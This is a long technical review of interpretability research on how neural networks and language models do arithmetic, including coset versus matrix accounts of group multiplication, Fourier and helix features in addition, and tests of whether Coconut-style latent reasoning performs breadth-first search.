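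In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to combine pairs, x and y, of the 120 rearrangements of five objects. They proposed that the networks turn x and y into matrices, multiply them, and then multiply the result by the matrix that undoes a candidate answer j. The score for j is the character (the trace) of the final matrix. It is highest when j is correct, because undoing j then returns every object to its original place. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the character is 2 cos(ω(x + y − j)), so Clock's formula is a special case of this algorithm.

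Part of their evidence was that two characters accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the logits. One came from the sign representation, which uses +1 and −1, and the other from the standard representation, whose character is the number of objects that stay in place, minus one. Replacing the logits with this two-character approximation reduced the loss by 70%.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up and concluded instead that the network never multiplies matrices. They found that almost every neuron's inputs took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup. For example, a neuron may receive 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 from each input, and the two values cancel exactly when the combined rearrangement puts object 5 in the first position. A set of such neurons can check every possible position of the objects, and together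 these positions identify the answer.

The form of the logits can't decide between the two accounts. Suppose that coset neurons check all 25 combinations of object and place, and that each correct placement gives a candidate one vote. The votes then differ from the standard character by exactly 1 for every candidate:

| Candidate compared with the correct answer | Number of candidates | Placements that agree | Standard character | Sign |
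|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 1 | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| Two objects swapped | 10 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Three objects rotated | 20 | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| One object in the right place | 45 | 1 | 0 | +1 or −1 |
| No object in the right place | 44 | 0 | −1 | +1 or −1 |

This constant makes no difference to softmax, so the two procedures also give the same probabilities. Both produce secondary peaks at the ten candidates one swap away from the correct answer, and the sign lowers these peaks in both procedures. None of the peaks indicates that the network evaluated a swap.

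Chughtai and colleagues also tested the neurons directly. When they removed the part of the neurons' values that corresponds to the standard matrix of the product, the loss rose from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Removing the parts that depend on only one input changed nothing, although these made up about 77% of the variation in the neurons concerned. But this experiment doesn't settle which algorithm the network uses either. The entries of the standard matrices, together with a constant, contain the same information as the 25 placements, so removing the matrix also removes all information about which object goes where.

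The small number of distinct values favours the coset account of Stander and colleagues, which predicts five. The matrix multiplication proposed by Chughtai and colleagues would work equally well if a neuron's input took a different value for each of the 120 rearrangements, so their proposal gives no reason to expect five.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) gives another explanation of these networks, based on what it calls a ρ-set circuit, and tests it with compact proofs. Such proofs are useful in this dispute because they depend on how a network's weights produce its answers, not only on the form of the logits. If one explanation leads to a higher guaranteed accuracy than another for the same amount of computation, it captures more of what the weights do. A loose guarantee is harder to interpret, because the explanation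 may be wrong, or the proof may not account for errors that cancel, as with the 48% to 70% bounds for Pizza.

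## Secondary peaks when language models do arithmetic

Language models usually add ordinary numbers, so their sums don't wrap around as they do on a clock. Their logits still contain waves like those in the small networks, and these waves help to explain a common mistake, which is being off by exactly 10. GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, gets 19.5% of additions of two numbers below 100 wrong. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that when its wrong answer is a number, it is 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%.

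GPT-J treats every whole number up to 361 as a single token, the unit of text that a model reads and writes. For 36 + 59, the answers 85 and 95 therefore each have one logit and compete directly.

### Periodic structure in the intermediate logits

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) had already reported the waves in an older model, the 48-layer GPT-2-XL. They fine-tuned it on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260, until it answered 99.74% of unseen questions correctly. They then applied the output layer separately to the contribution of each attention layer and each MLP layer (a layer of ordinary neurons).

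For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raised the logits of all even numbers. The attention in layer 40 raised numbers that leave the same remainder as the answer, 108, when divided by 5 or 10. Across the test questions, the strongest short (high-frequency) waves had periods, or distances between crests, of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Long waves raised all numbers of roughly the right size. The sum of the five strongest waves in the final logits was highest at 108.

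To test what each kind of layer contributes, Zhou and colleagues changed the layers' outputs as little as possible while removing either the long or the short waves from their direct effect on the logits. The cut-off was a period of about 10. Accuracy fell as follows:

| Waves removed | From attention only | From MLPs only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

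After the researchers removed the long waves from the MLPs, the model still got the last digit right but made errors of 10, 50 or 100. After they removed the short waves from attention, all errors were smaller than 6. They conclude that MLPs mainly supply the approximate size of the answer and attention mainly supplies its last digit. But the MLPs evidently also carry information about the last digit, which matters more when attention does not supply it. Removing short waves from the MLPs lowers accuracy by less than two percentage points when attention is intact, but by about 51 points when attention has lost its short waves too.

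The researchers also trained a GPT-2-XL on addition from scratch, which serves as an approximate control. It had no strong short waves, and although it reached only 94.4% accuracy, none of its answers was off by more than 2, so it also lacked the errors of 10. Pre-training changes much else in a model, but an experiment with the smaller GPT-2 suggests that the embeddings matter. Trained from scratch, GPT-2 reached 54% accuracy. With pre-trained number embeddings and random initial weights everywhere else, it reached 100% in all five runs. In pre-trained models, these embeddings already contain waves with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

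Zhou and colleagues also examined the mistakes of models whose internal states they couldn't inspect. Every wrong answer from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 87% of those from PaLM-2, was off by a multiple of 10. The researchers suggest that these models use similar waves. The errors alone are weak evidence for that, because someone who adds column by column and forgets to carry a one is also off by a multiple of 10.

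### An example with four waves

Suppose a model's logits are the sum of four equally strong waves with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, all with a crest at the correct answer. Relative to the correct answer, a candidate at distance d has a score of

¼ [cos(2πd/2) + cos(2πd/5) + cos(2πd/10) + cos(2πd/100)].

The values in the table illustrate the principle. They are not measurements, and real models don't give the four waves equal weight.

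| Distance from the correct answer | Periods 2, 5 and 10 together | Period 100 | Share of the correct score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 28% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 37% |
| 5 | −1.00 | 0.95 | −1% |
| 10 | 3.00 | 0.81 | 95% |
| 20 | 3.00 | 0.31 | 83% |
| 50 | 3.00 | −1.00 | 50% |
| 100 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 100% |

The three short waves all repeat every ten steps, so they contribute equally to 85, 95 and 105. Only the wave of period 100 separates these answers, and it falls very little over ten steps. The peaks at 85 and 105 are side lobes, like those in modular networks with few frequencies. An answer off by 100 gets the same score as the correct one, so something else, such as a longer wave, must rule it out.

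A small error in the long, period-100 wave is enough to make a side lobe the model's answer. If the wave's crest lies more than five steps (a twentieth of a turn) below the correct answer, the candidate that is 10 too low gets the highest score. In the period-10 wave, a five-step shift is half a turn and would turn the wave upside down. The long wave therefore has to be far more precise, relative to its length, than a wave that only has to identify the last digit.

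### Numbers on a helix

The four periods in the example are the ones Kantamneni and Tegmark used. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% correctly, respectively. The researchers described the internal state for a number x with nine functions: x itself, plus a cosine and a sine for each of the four periods. They call the shape a generalised helix because a circle combined with a straight line makes a helix.

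To see whether the models use this shape, they ran each model on a different problem, x′ + y, and replaced the state at x′ with the helix's version of x. Then they measured how much the logit of x + y rose. Copying in the real state for x is the natural upper reference. In GPT-J, these were the largest effects in any layer:

| Replacement for the state at x′ | Rise in the logit of x + y |
|---|---|
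| Real state for x | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Best general-purpose summary (principal components) | 6.13 |
| Polynomial | 3.09 |

The helix had 86% of the effect of the real state. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result. Deleting the helix from the state hurt performance about as much as deleting the whole state. This is good evidence that GPT-J uses the helix to represent the numbers it adds. On some other tasks, including integer division and multiplication by 1.5, the general-purpose summary did better than the helix, so the states also contain something that the helix misses.

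The evidence for how the models add is weaker. At the equals sign, a helix for x + y fitted the states, and Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use Clock. But Pizza also ends with the circular position of x + y, so finding that position doesn't show which algorithm the models use. The researchers acknowledge that they could not isolate the multiplication that Clock requires. In Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models, the helix for x + y also explained less than it did in the other two, and they think this model likely uses a modified algorithm.

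If GPT-J's errors came mainly from forgotten carries, most answers that are 10 too low should come from problems whose last digits add up to 10 or more. When this was tested, such problems were not significantly more common among these errors than among the others. The test doesn't rule out an occasional forgotten carry, but it makes forgotten carries an unlikely explanation for nearly half of the numerical errors.

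A better explanation may lie in the final logits. Their strongest wave usually had a period of 10, which also raises the logits of the answers 10 above and 10 below the correct one. A straight line fitted to the logits almost always sloped downwards, which favours smaller answers. In the four-wave example, where each wave has a height of 1, the correct answer's logit is only 0.19 higher than that of the answer 10 below it. Adding a downward slope of 0.02 per step would give the lower answer the higher logit. This could explain why GPT-J is more often 10 too low than 10 too high, even if no part of the model computes the lower number.

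### Adding with many partial rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) give a different explanation of arithmetic in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, as well as two sizes of Llama 3, and argue that the models combine many simple rules, none of which gives the answer alone. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and late layer were enough to answer correctly.

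One neuron in this model is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond when an input is even or when the result leaves a certain remainder after division by a given number. For 226 − 68, each neuron whose rule fits raises the logit of 158 slightly, and together they make it the highest. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such rule. A match required a 60% overlap between the problems that activated the neuron and those that fit the rule, so many of the matches may be loose.

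When the researchers deleted all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on problems that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and accuracy on other problems fell less. Deleting neurons for several rules that apply to the same problem lowered accuracy much more than deleting the same number of neurons for unrelated rules.

Nikankin and colleagues also looked for the cause of wrong answers. Problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, but together these neurons raised the correct answer's logit slightly less. An error also depends on how much the same neurons raise the logit of the wrong answer the model chose, which this comparison leaves out.

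In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues found a similar combination of rules in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a set of features, most of them inactive at any moment, to imitate the model's MLP layers, then traced how the features affect one another. For 36 + 59, one path combines the last digits 6 and 9 and favours answers ending in 5. Another computes an approximate sum of around 92, and together the two paths favour 95.

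The researchers then reversed the sign of individual groups of features. Reversing the features for "ends in 6" made the model answer 98, which is still in the nineties but has the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same pattern, reversing the features for "ends in 9" should have given 92, with the last digit of 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits. The clearer result is that the two paths are separable. Disrupting the last digit left the estimate of size mostly intact, and disrupting the estimate did not affect the last-digit path.

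The model needs features for specific pairs of digits as an intermediate step between the separate digits and their sum. Suppose a feature adds a contribution from each digit and becomes active when the total is above zero. If it is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which sums to 5, because these two pairs contain the same four contributions. So no feature of this kind can detect a sum of 5 directly from the separate digits. In Haiku, features for pairs such as 6 and 9 provide the intermediate step.

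### Why both accounts predict peaks ten apart

If the correct answer is 95, a rule for the last digit supports 85, 95 and 105 equally. A rule for approximate size supports 95 most, but it also gives some support to 85 and 105 if its range is wide or its edges are gradual. So a model made of partial rules would also have secondary peaks 10 away from the correct answer.

The same model could have periodic logits as well. Let d be the distance from the correct answer. A rule that gives 1 to every number with the correct last digit and 0 to all others is exactly equal to

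(1/10) [1 + 2 cos(2πd/10) + 2 cos(2πd/5) + 2 cos(6πd/10) + 2 cos(8πd/10) + cos(πd)].

These waves have periods of 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and 2. Zhou and colleagues found all of these except 3.3 for addition. The exact rule would make the wave of period 3.3 as strong as the wave of period 5, so its absence is slight evidence against such a clean rule. But finding the other four in the logits does not show whether the model rotates numbers around circles or looks up their last digits.

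Many interventions also fail to distinguish the two accounts. If an analyst removes all information about size, both accounts predict errors that are multiples of 10. Deleting the neurons for one rule is less informative than it seems, because a neuron whose input is a wave is strongly active for only some problems, and deleting it would likewise reduce accuracy more on some problems than on others.

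A better test compares problems that have the same answer but different last digits in the inputs, such as 36 + 59 and 35 + 60. A component that looks up the pair 6 and 9 should matter for the first problem but not the second, while a component that carries a period-10 wave in x + y should matter equally for both. The features for digit pairs in Haiku behave like a lookup, while many late neurons in GPT-J are periodic in x + y. One model could do both, with early layers looking up digit pairs and later layers representing the result as a wave.

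If the model relies on rules that the helix's nine functions can't express, replacing its internal states with the helix should lose part of the effect. The 14% shortfall in GPT-J allows for some such rules. Ameisen and colleagues found features in Haiku for sums that begin with particular digits, such as 9, and note that Fourier terms do not describe these features. But they regard the helix account as complementary to their own, because their other features, for size and last digit, resemble the helix's long and short waves.

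### A wrong answer that may have its own route

A high logit for a wrong remainder in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, may have a different cause. A commenter on an online forum reports that when the model completes "15 mod 7 =", its most likely next token is 8, and the correct answer, 1, is second. Since 15 − 7 is 8, one part of the model may be subtracting while another finds the remainder. If so, the high logit for 8 would reflect real competition between two computations.

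The peak could still be a by-product. The numbers 1, 8 and 15 all leave remainder 1 when divided by 7, so a wave of period 7 would raise the logits of all three, just as a wave of period 10 raises 85 along with 95. If the model also gave higher logits to numbers of a certain size, 8 could score higher than 1 without the model doing any subtraction.

The problem 13 mod 4, whose answer is also 1, would help distinguish these explanations. Subtraction would produce one extra peak, at 9, whereas a wave of period 4 would produce extra peaks at both 5 and 9. An analyst would need many such problems, because a single wrong answer might be specific to its prompt. As a forward-pass control, the analyst could replace "mod" with a meaningless word. If 8 still had the highest logit, the peak would not depend on the model trying to find a remainder, although the model might be subtracting by default.

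The decisive test would be an ablation in which the analyst finds the components that Gemma needs for "15 − 7 =" and replaces their outputs with average values while the model works on "15 mod 7 =". If a separate route does the subtraction, the logit of 8 should fall while that of 1 stays about the same. If one computation produces both peaks, both should fall. The analyst would again need random ablations of the same size for comparison.

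Subtraction can't explain every wrong remainder. For 1025 mod 57, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave probabilities of 53% to 59 and 46% to 58. The correct answer is 56, the largest possible remainder after division by 57. Subtracting 57 from 1025 would have given 968. On 56 similar problems, the model's most likely answer was usually right or within 3 of the right one. This pattern looks more like an estimate of size with an unreliable last digit than like subtraction.

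### Values that a model contains but does not pass on

Finding the number 8 in Gemma's internal states would not show that the model uses it. *Represented Is Not Computed* (Darade and Thorat, 2026) demonstrates the difference between representing a value and using it, with small transformers that extract a digit from a number written in another base. The inputs are a number N, a base B and a digit position D, counted from zero on the right. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the answer is 15. The obvious method is to compute B^D, divide N by it, round down, and take the remainder after dividing by B.

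Three ten-layer transformers averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of N and B that were absent from the training data. Darade and Thorat used linear probes, which estimate a chosen quantity as a weighted sum of the numbers in an internal state. The probes recovered B to the power D almost perfectly (R² of 1.00) from the states at D's position in the input, and the quotient nearly as well (0.96). The states therefore seemed to contain the intermediate results of the obvious method.

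Probes could already recover the intermediate values fairly well from untrained networks with random weights, and in some cases nearly as well as after training. A high probe score therefore does not prove that a network learned to compute the value.

To find out what the output uses, the researchers changed only what the output positions read from the position of D. They took the replacement from a second input that differed in a single number. If the output read the quotient there, changing any of the three numbers should change the answer. For example, with B = 16 and D = 1, switching to the quotient for N = 100 should change the answer from 15 to 6. These were the average results:

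| Number that differed in the second input | Original answer kept | Answer changed to that of the second input |
|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 99.84% |

The output therefore got information from this position about which digit to extract, but no usable information about N or B. The state contained the quotient, but the route to the output did not carry it. A search for the most important connections showed that N, B and D reach the output positions by mostly separate routes. With only about a fifth of the possible connections between positions kept, average accuracy was still 93.4%.

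Darade and Thorat rule out only the route that the probes had made plausible, in which the network computes the quotient at the position of D and sends it to the output. They don't claim that the network never divides. It could still do so by combining the three numbers at the output positions, whose computation they did not analyze.

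## Several candidate answers at once in models that reason in hidden states

Some language models do their intermediate reasoning in hidden states instead of in words. To find out what such a state contains, researchers usually convert it into probabilities for the next word. Often several words get a substantial probability, which could suggest that the model is following several lines of reasoning at once. This is again an inference from secondary peaks to a computation, and several groups have now tested it with matched controls.

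### Training a model to reason without words

A model that reasons step by step normally writes each step as text and reads it back before continuing. To write each token, it turns its last hidden state into logits and picks one token. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut (Chain of Continuous Thought), a method that skips this choice and feeds the last hidden state back into the model as its next input. A hidden state used this way is called a *latent thought*.

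Training starts with written reasoning. Each stage replaces one more written step with latent thoughts, beginning with the first step, until no written steps remain. For logic puzzles with up to six steps, Hao and colleagues used one thought per step and six stages. The training loss covers only the text that follows the thoughts, so a thought doesn't have to reproduce the step it replaces, as long as it helps the model predict that text.

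CODI, a later method, has no such stages. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) describes how CODI trains a model that writes out its reasoning alongside one that uses latent thoughts. Training pushes the second model's hidden state at one key token towards the first model's state at the same token.

### The breadth-first-search claim

Hao and colleagues designed ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles meant to require planning. In a small puzzle of this kind, every dax is a wug, every dax is a zug, and every wug is a blicket. Rex is a dax, and the question is whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple. The statements form a graph with arrows from Rex to dax, from dax to wug and zug, and from wug to blicket.

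A *breadth-first search* visits every node one step from the start, then every node two steps away, and so on. From Rex it reaches dax, then wug and zug together, then blicket. A search that follows one branch at a time might try zug first, reach a dead end and have to go back. Written reasoning has the same weakness, because each sentence commits the model to one branch. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of latent thoughts in chess, explains that latent thoughts might avoid this weakness because the model never has to settle on one word, so a single vector could in principle represent several next steps.

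To see whether this happens, Hao and colleagues stopped the latent reasoning after a set number of thoughts, made the model continue in words, and recorded the probability of each possible next category. In their main example, Alex belongs to the categories lempus, sterpus, zhorpus and grimpus. After one thought, lempus had the highest probability, 0.33. After two thoughts, rorpus, which follows from grimpus and not from lempus, had a probability of 0.87. Across the test puzzles, the probability was spread over several candidates after the first thought and was more concentrated after the second.

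Hao and colleagues concluded that a latent thought in their Coconut model "can encode multiple alternative next reasoning steps", which lets the model search breadth-first. They call this search a fundamental mechanism behind the model's improvement as it uses more latent thoughts.

The example shows that the model had not settled on lempus after one thought. But the probabilities would look the same if the thought contained no candidates and the model worked out each next word from the text of the puzzle. An undecided model also spreads its probability over several words, whether or not it is exploring each of them.

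Hao and colleagues' own accuracy figures, all for GPT-2, already give a reason for doubt. GSM8k, the second task, consists of grade-school arithmetic problems.

| Training method | ProsQA | GSM8k |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 97.0% | 34.1% |
| Same stages, with learned pause tokens instead of thoughts | 96.6% | 24.1% |
| Same stages, with nothing in place of the removed steps | 95.5% | 21.6% |
| Latent thoughts without the stages | 76.1% | 14.4% |
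| Written reasoning | 77.5% | 42.9% |
| Answers only | 76.7% | 16.5% |

On ProsQA, Coconut keeps nearly all of its advantage without latent thoughts but loses it without staged training. Hao and colleagues noted that the versions without thoughts did well, and suggested that computing capacity may not be the bottleneck on the logic tasks. On GSM8k, by contrast, latent thoughts add ten percentage points over pause tokens.

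### What a transformer could do

*Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) gives a theoretical construction of a transformer that does search a graph the way Hao and colleagues describe. Each node has its own vector, and the i-th latent thought is the average of the vectors of all nodes reachable in i steps. The paper calls this a superposition, by analogy with quantum mechanics.

The nodes in such an average are easy to identify. Suppose the node vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. If the thought averages n of them, its dot product is 1/n with the vector of each included node and zero with all the others. The output layer could therefore raise the logits of all n nodes at once. To answer the question, the model would only need to check which of the two possible answers has a positive dot product with the thought.

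The construction proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. A trained model might solve the same puzzles in another way, just as different networks learned different algorithms for modular addition. The construction also implies that the probability should spread over more nodes with each thought, because the number of reachable nodes in a branching graph usually grows. Hao and colleagues instead saw it narrow, which they attribute to the model gradually eliminating unpromising paths. Both widening and narrowing can be reconciled with the claim that the model considers several candidates at once, so that claim needs evidence beyond the readout.

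### The same pattern without latent recurrence

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, tested the claim with models that lack one part of the proposed mechanism. They trained GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, separately on ProsQA and on an enlarged version of GSM8k. Besides Coconut and CODI, both with six latent thoughts, they studied four controls:

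| Control | How it differs from Coconut | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Pause-as-thought | Learned tokens replace the fed-back hidden states; the format and training stages stay the same | Recurrence, the feeding back of hidden states |
| Altered curriculum | With a probability of 0.3, training draws on another stage; recurrence stays | The order of the training stages |
| Written reasoning | GPT-2 trained to write out its steps | Ordinary training on the task |
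| Base GPT-2 | No training on the task | The readout itself |

For each puzzle, they measured the probability of each candidate one step from the start after one thought, two steps from the start after two thoughts, and so on. The table gives two results for the three most similar models. "Spread" is 0 if one candidate has all the probability and 1 if all candidates are equally probable. "Correct" is the percentage of puzzles in which the most probable candidate is correct.

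| Thoughts | Coconut: spread | Coconut: correct | Pause-as-thought: spread | Pause-as-thought: correct | Altered curriculum: spread | Altered curriculum: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 | 64% | 0.51 | 65% | 0.44 | 91% |
| 1 | 0.47 | 65% | 0.51 | 65% | 0.46 | 91% |
| 2 | 0.48 | 63% | 0.48 | 72% | 0.32 | 89% |
| 3 | 0.26 | 85% | 0.23 | 89% | 0.37 | 87% |
| 4 | 0.14 | 93% | 0.13 | 97% | 0.38 | 71% |

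In Coconut, probability is first spread out and then concentrates on correct nodes, as Hao and colleagues described. Pause-as-thought shows the same pattern without ever feeding a hidden state back into the model, so the pattern does not require recurrence.

The first row is a forward-pass control within Coconut itself. The readout over the same candidates is almost the same with no latent thoughts as after one, so whatever spreads the probability over them was present before the first latent thought.

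The early spread is also weaker evidence than it appears. After one thought, Coconut and pause-as-thought both put almost all their probability on words outside the candidate list, and the candidates' combined probability rounded to zero. Spread measures only how the candidates share their probability, so it can be near 0.5 even when the total is negligible. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) reports a related problem with Coconut, whose reasoning pattern collapsed when the researchers ran the trained model. They had to modify Coconut before they could study the search claim systematically.

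The later narrowing could also be a by-product of the measurement. Each thought moves the readout one step deeper into the graph, where the candidates are closer to the answer. Hao and colleagues found that the model judges nodes near the end of a path more accurately. The readout could therefore concentrate more on the correct node just because the choice gets easier, even if the model doesn't carry several paths from one thought to the next.

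The altered curriculum reversed the trend in GPT-2. With recurrence still in place, the share of correct candidates fell from 91% to 71%. This model could probably still write out early steps because it continued to practise the early stages, whereas Coconut spent the end of its training on the last stage only. When Aswal and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters, pause-as-thought again matched Coconut, but the altered curriculum no longer reversed the trend.

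Base GPT-2 never showed the pattern, since it gave the candidates very little probability at any depth. The readout alone therefore does not create the pattern, and some training on the task is necessary. The most likely source is the staged curriculum that Coconut and pause-as-thought share.

### Removing the thoughts

Even if a pattern has another origin, the model might use the thoughts in which it appears. Aswal and colleagues tested this by removing all the thoughts from the trained GPT-2 models:

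| Model | ProsQA, with thoughts | ProsQA, without | GSM8k, with thoughts | GSM8k, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Pause-as-thought | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Altered curriculum | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |

The supposed sign of parallel search, several candidates appearing in the readout at once, is clearest on ProsQA, the task where the search claim originated. Without its thoughts, Coconut solves one fewer puzzle in 500 on that task, so a search in the thoughts cannot explain its accuracy. On arithmetic, removing the thoughts lowers accuracy by 28 percentage points, but when Aswal and colleagues decoded the thoughts into tokens, they seldom found two or more different intermediate results in the same thought.

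Other researchers obtained the same result on the logic puzzles with different methods. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cut the latent reasoning short and forced the model to answer. On ProsQA, Coconut almost always gave the same answer without latent thoughts as with all six. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, compared the probabilities of the two possible answers directly. Removing the thoughts lowered performance by at most one percentage point in GPT-2 and three other models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. Aswal and colleagues also cite Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found that performance persisted when they disturbed or removed latent thoughts.

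Dilgren and Wiegreffe then separated the effect of the thoughts from the effect of the training. They trained each model to answer in three ways: directly, after writing out the reasoning, or after latent thoughts. The GPT-2 version trained with Coconut scored 94.2% on ProsQA both directly and with latent thoughts. A GPT-2 model trained only on answers scored 76.0%. So learning from written solutions improved the model's answers, but using latent thoughts when answering did not improve them further.

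Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also propose that the node with the highest probability in Hao and colleagues' plots is simply the model's final answer. Their results with GPT-2 support this. When they compared all the categories in a puzzle, the final answer had the highest probability from the start, before any thoughts. In a model that wrote out its reasoning, the correct next step had the highest probability until the end, when the final answer did. The proposal does not fit Hao and colleagues' example exactly, because that example compared only the four categories that Alex belongs to as candidates for the first step. But a readout limited to possible next steps could easily miss a final answer that scores higher than all of them.

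The losses on arithmetic may overstate how much the thoughts help, because removing them puts a model into a format it may never have practised, which is a general limit of ablation. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's three-way GPT-2 model had practised direct answers, and it scored 22.1% on arithmetic with Coconut's thoughts and 22.4% when answering directly. The 7.7% in the table therefore probably understates what a network of this size can do without thoughts. The comparison is imperfect, because a Coconut model trained for latent reasoning alone scored 33.1%, so training for three ways of answering may have weakened the latent one.

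The altered-curriculum model scored eight points higher without thoughts than with them. Its training had continued to include examples from other stages, some with written reasoning. Without thoughts, it may have gone back to writing out its steps, which would explain why its score of 39.1% is close to the 41.9% of the model trained on written reasoning.

### Swapping thoughts between problems

Aswal and colleagues next kept the thoughts in place but changed their contents. They ran a model on one problem and saved its internal states, then ran it on a second problem with a different answer. During the second run, they replaced the states at chosen positions with those from the first, a technique called *activation patching*. If the replaced positions carry the answer, the output should move towards that of the first run.

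They scored the effect as

recovery = 1 − (distance from the first run's output with the patch) / (distance without it).

The distance measures how much the two runs' probabilities for the next tokens differ. If it is 2.0 without the patch and 0.5 with it, recovery is 0.75. A recovery of 1 means the patch fully restores the first output, 0 means it does nothing, and a negative value means it makes the match worse.

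On ProsQA, patching the puzzle's text restored much of the output, while patching the thoughts restored nothing. On arithmetic, patching single thoughts had small effects, but patching all of them together gave the strongest recovery in Coconut, CODI and the altered-curriculum model. The thoughts could then override the text of the wrong problem.

The result for Coconut did not carry over to the larger Llama model. Removing its thoughts lowered arithmetic accuracy from 33.2% to 12.1%, but patching all of them restored almost nothing. The missing positions may have disturbed the model more than the missing information did, or the thoughts may be useful only with the right problem text. Pause-as-thought's accuracy on Llama also fell, from 26.8% to 3.9%, so a large loss after removal is not evidence of recurrent reasoning.

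### Why Aswal and colleagues call influence graded

Earlier studies tended to classify thoughts as either used or bypassed. Aswal and colleagues argue that a thought can have any amount of influence, including too little to detect by removing the thought. They looked for the directions within each thought in which a small change would affect the loss most. For Coconut on ProsQA, about 12 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions accounted for 95% of this sensitivity.

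Deleting these directions did not reduce accuracy on ProsQA, but amplifying them changed the answers of Coconut and pause-as-thought far more often than amplifying random directions. In Coconut on Llama, a single sensitive direction was found at each thought in a version of the test that used the model's own answers. Amplifying this direction tenfold changed 93% of the answers, while amplifying a random direction changed none. CODI's answers on the same task did not change even with amplification to 100 times the normal size.

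This experiment shows that later parts of Coconut can respond to the thoughts. It is weaker evidence that they respond to thoughts of normal strength, since a tenfold increase produces states the model would not reach by itself. Aswal and colleagues acknowledge this and describe influence on behaviour as necessary but not sufficient evidence for a mechanism. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) also intervenes on individual thoughts and, in Aswal and colleagues' summary, identifies early thoughts as hubs for steering the output. This supports the claim that thoughts can affect the output, but doesn't establish that they hold several candidates at once.

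### Could the model still be searching?

A defender of the original claim could argue that the pattern may still reflect search even though the control model shows it too. Coconut might search the graph with the help of recurrence, and Pause-as-thought might search it within its twelve layers. The control shows that recurrence can't be inferred from the pattern, but it leaves open whether either model searches. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also accept that some form of search might take place while the model reads the puzzle.

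Accepting that defence means giving up a central part of the claim, that the search advances from one latent thought to the next. In Coconut on ProsQA, the thoughts hardly changed, and using each thought as the prediction for the next explained 99.2% of the variation. The thoughts should change more than this if they held first the nodes one step away and then those two steps away. Some doubt remains, because the most influential directions make up less than 3% of a thought's length, and Aswal and colleagues found more change within them. A small search could be happening in those directions, but the model would have to be able to do without it.

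### Models trained from scratch

The best support for the original reading comes from models that never learned ordinary language. *Reasoning by Superposition* describes a two-layer transformer trained from scratch on a modified ProsQA. Dilgren and Wiegreffe report that its latent thoughts had larger inner products with the vectors of reachable nodes than with those of unreachable ones, as the construction predicts.

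Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained similar models with 2 to 12 layers. After each thought, the correct next node had the highest probability, but other neighbouring nodes kept a substantial share. Unlike in the fine-tuned GPT-2, these probabilities changed from step to step. The models also depended on their thoughts:

| Layers | Accuracy with thoughts | Accuracy without | Percentage points lost |
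|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.5% | 13.8% | 80.7 |
| 4 | 96.2% | 16.0% | 80.2 |
| 8 | 95.2% | 53.0% | 42.2 |
| 12 | 91.2% | 34.1% | 57.1 |

An accuracy of 13.8% is lower than guessing between two answers would give, and the training method may explain why. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained these models to name the first node after one thought, the second after two, and so on, so a model without thoughts may name a category near the start of the path instead of the final answer. Part of the drop would then come from the number of thoughts rather than their content. Training a version of pause-as-thought from scratch would show how large this part is.

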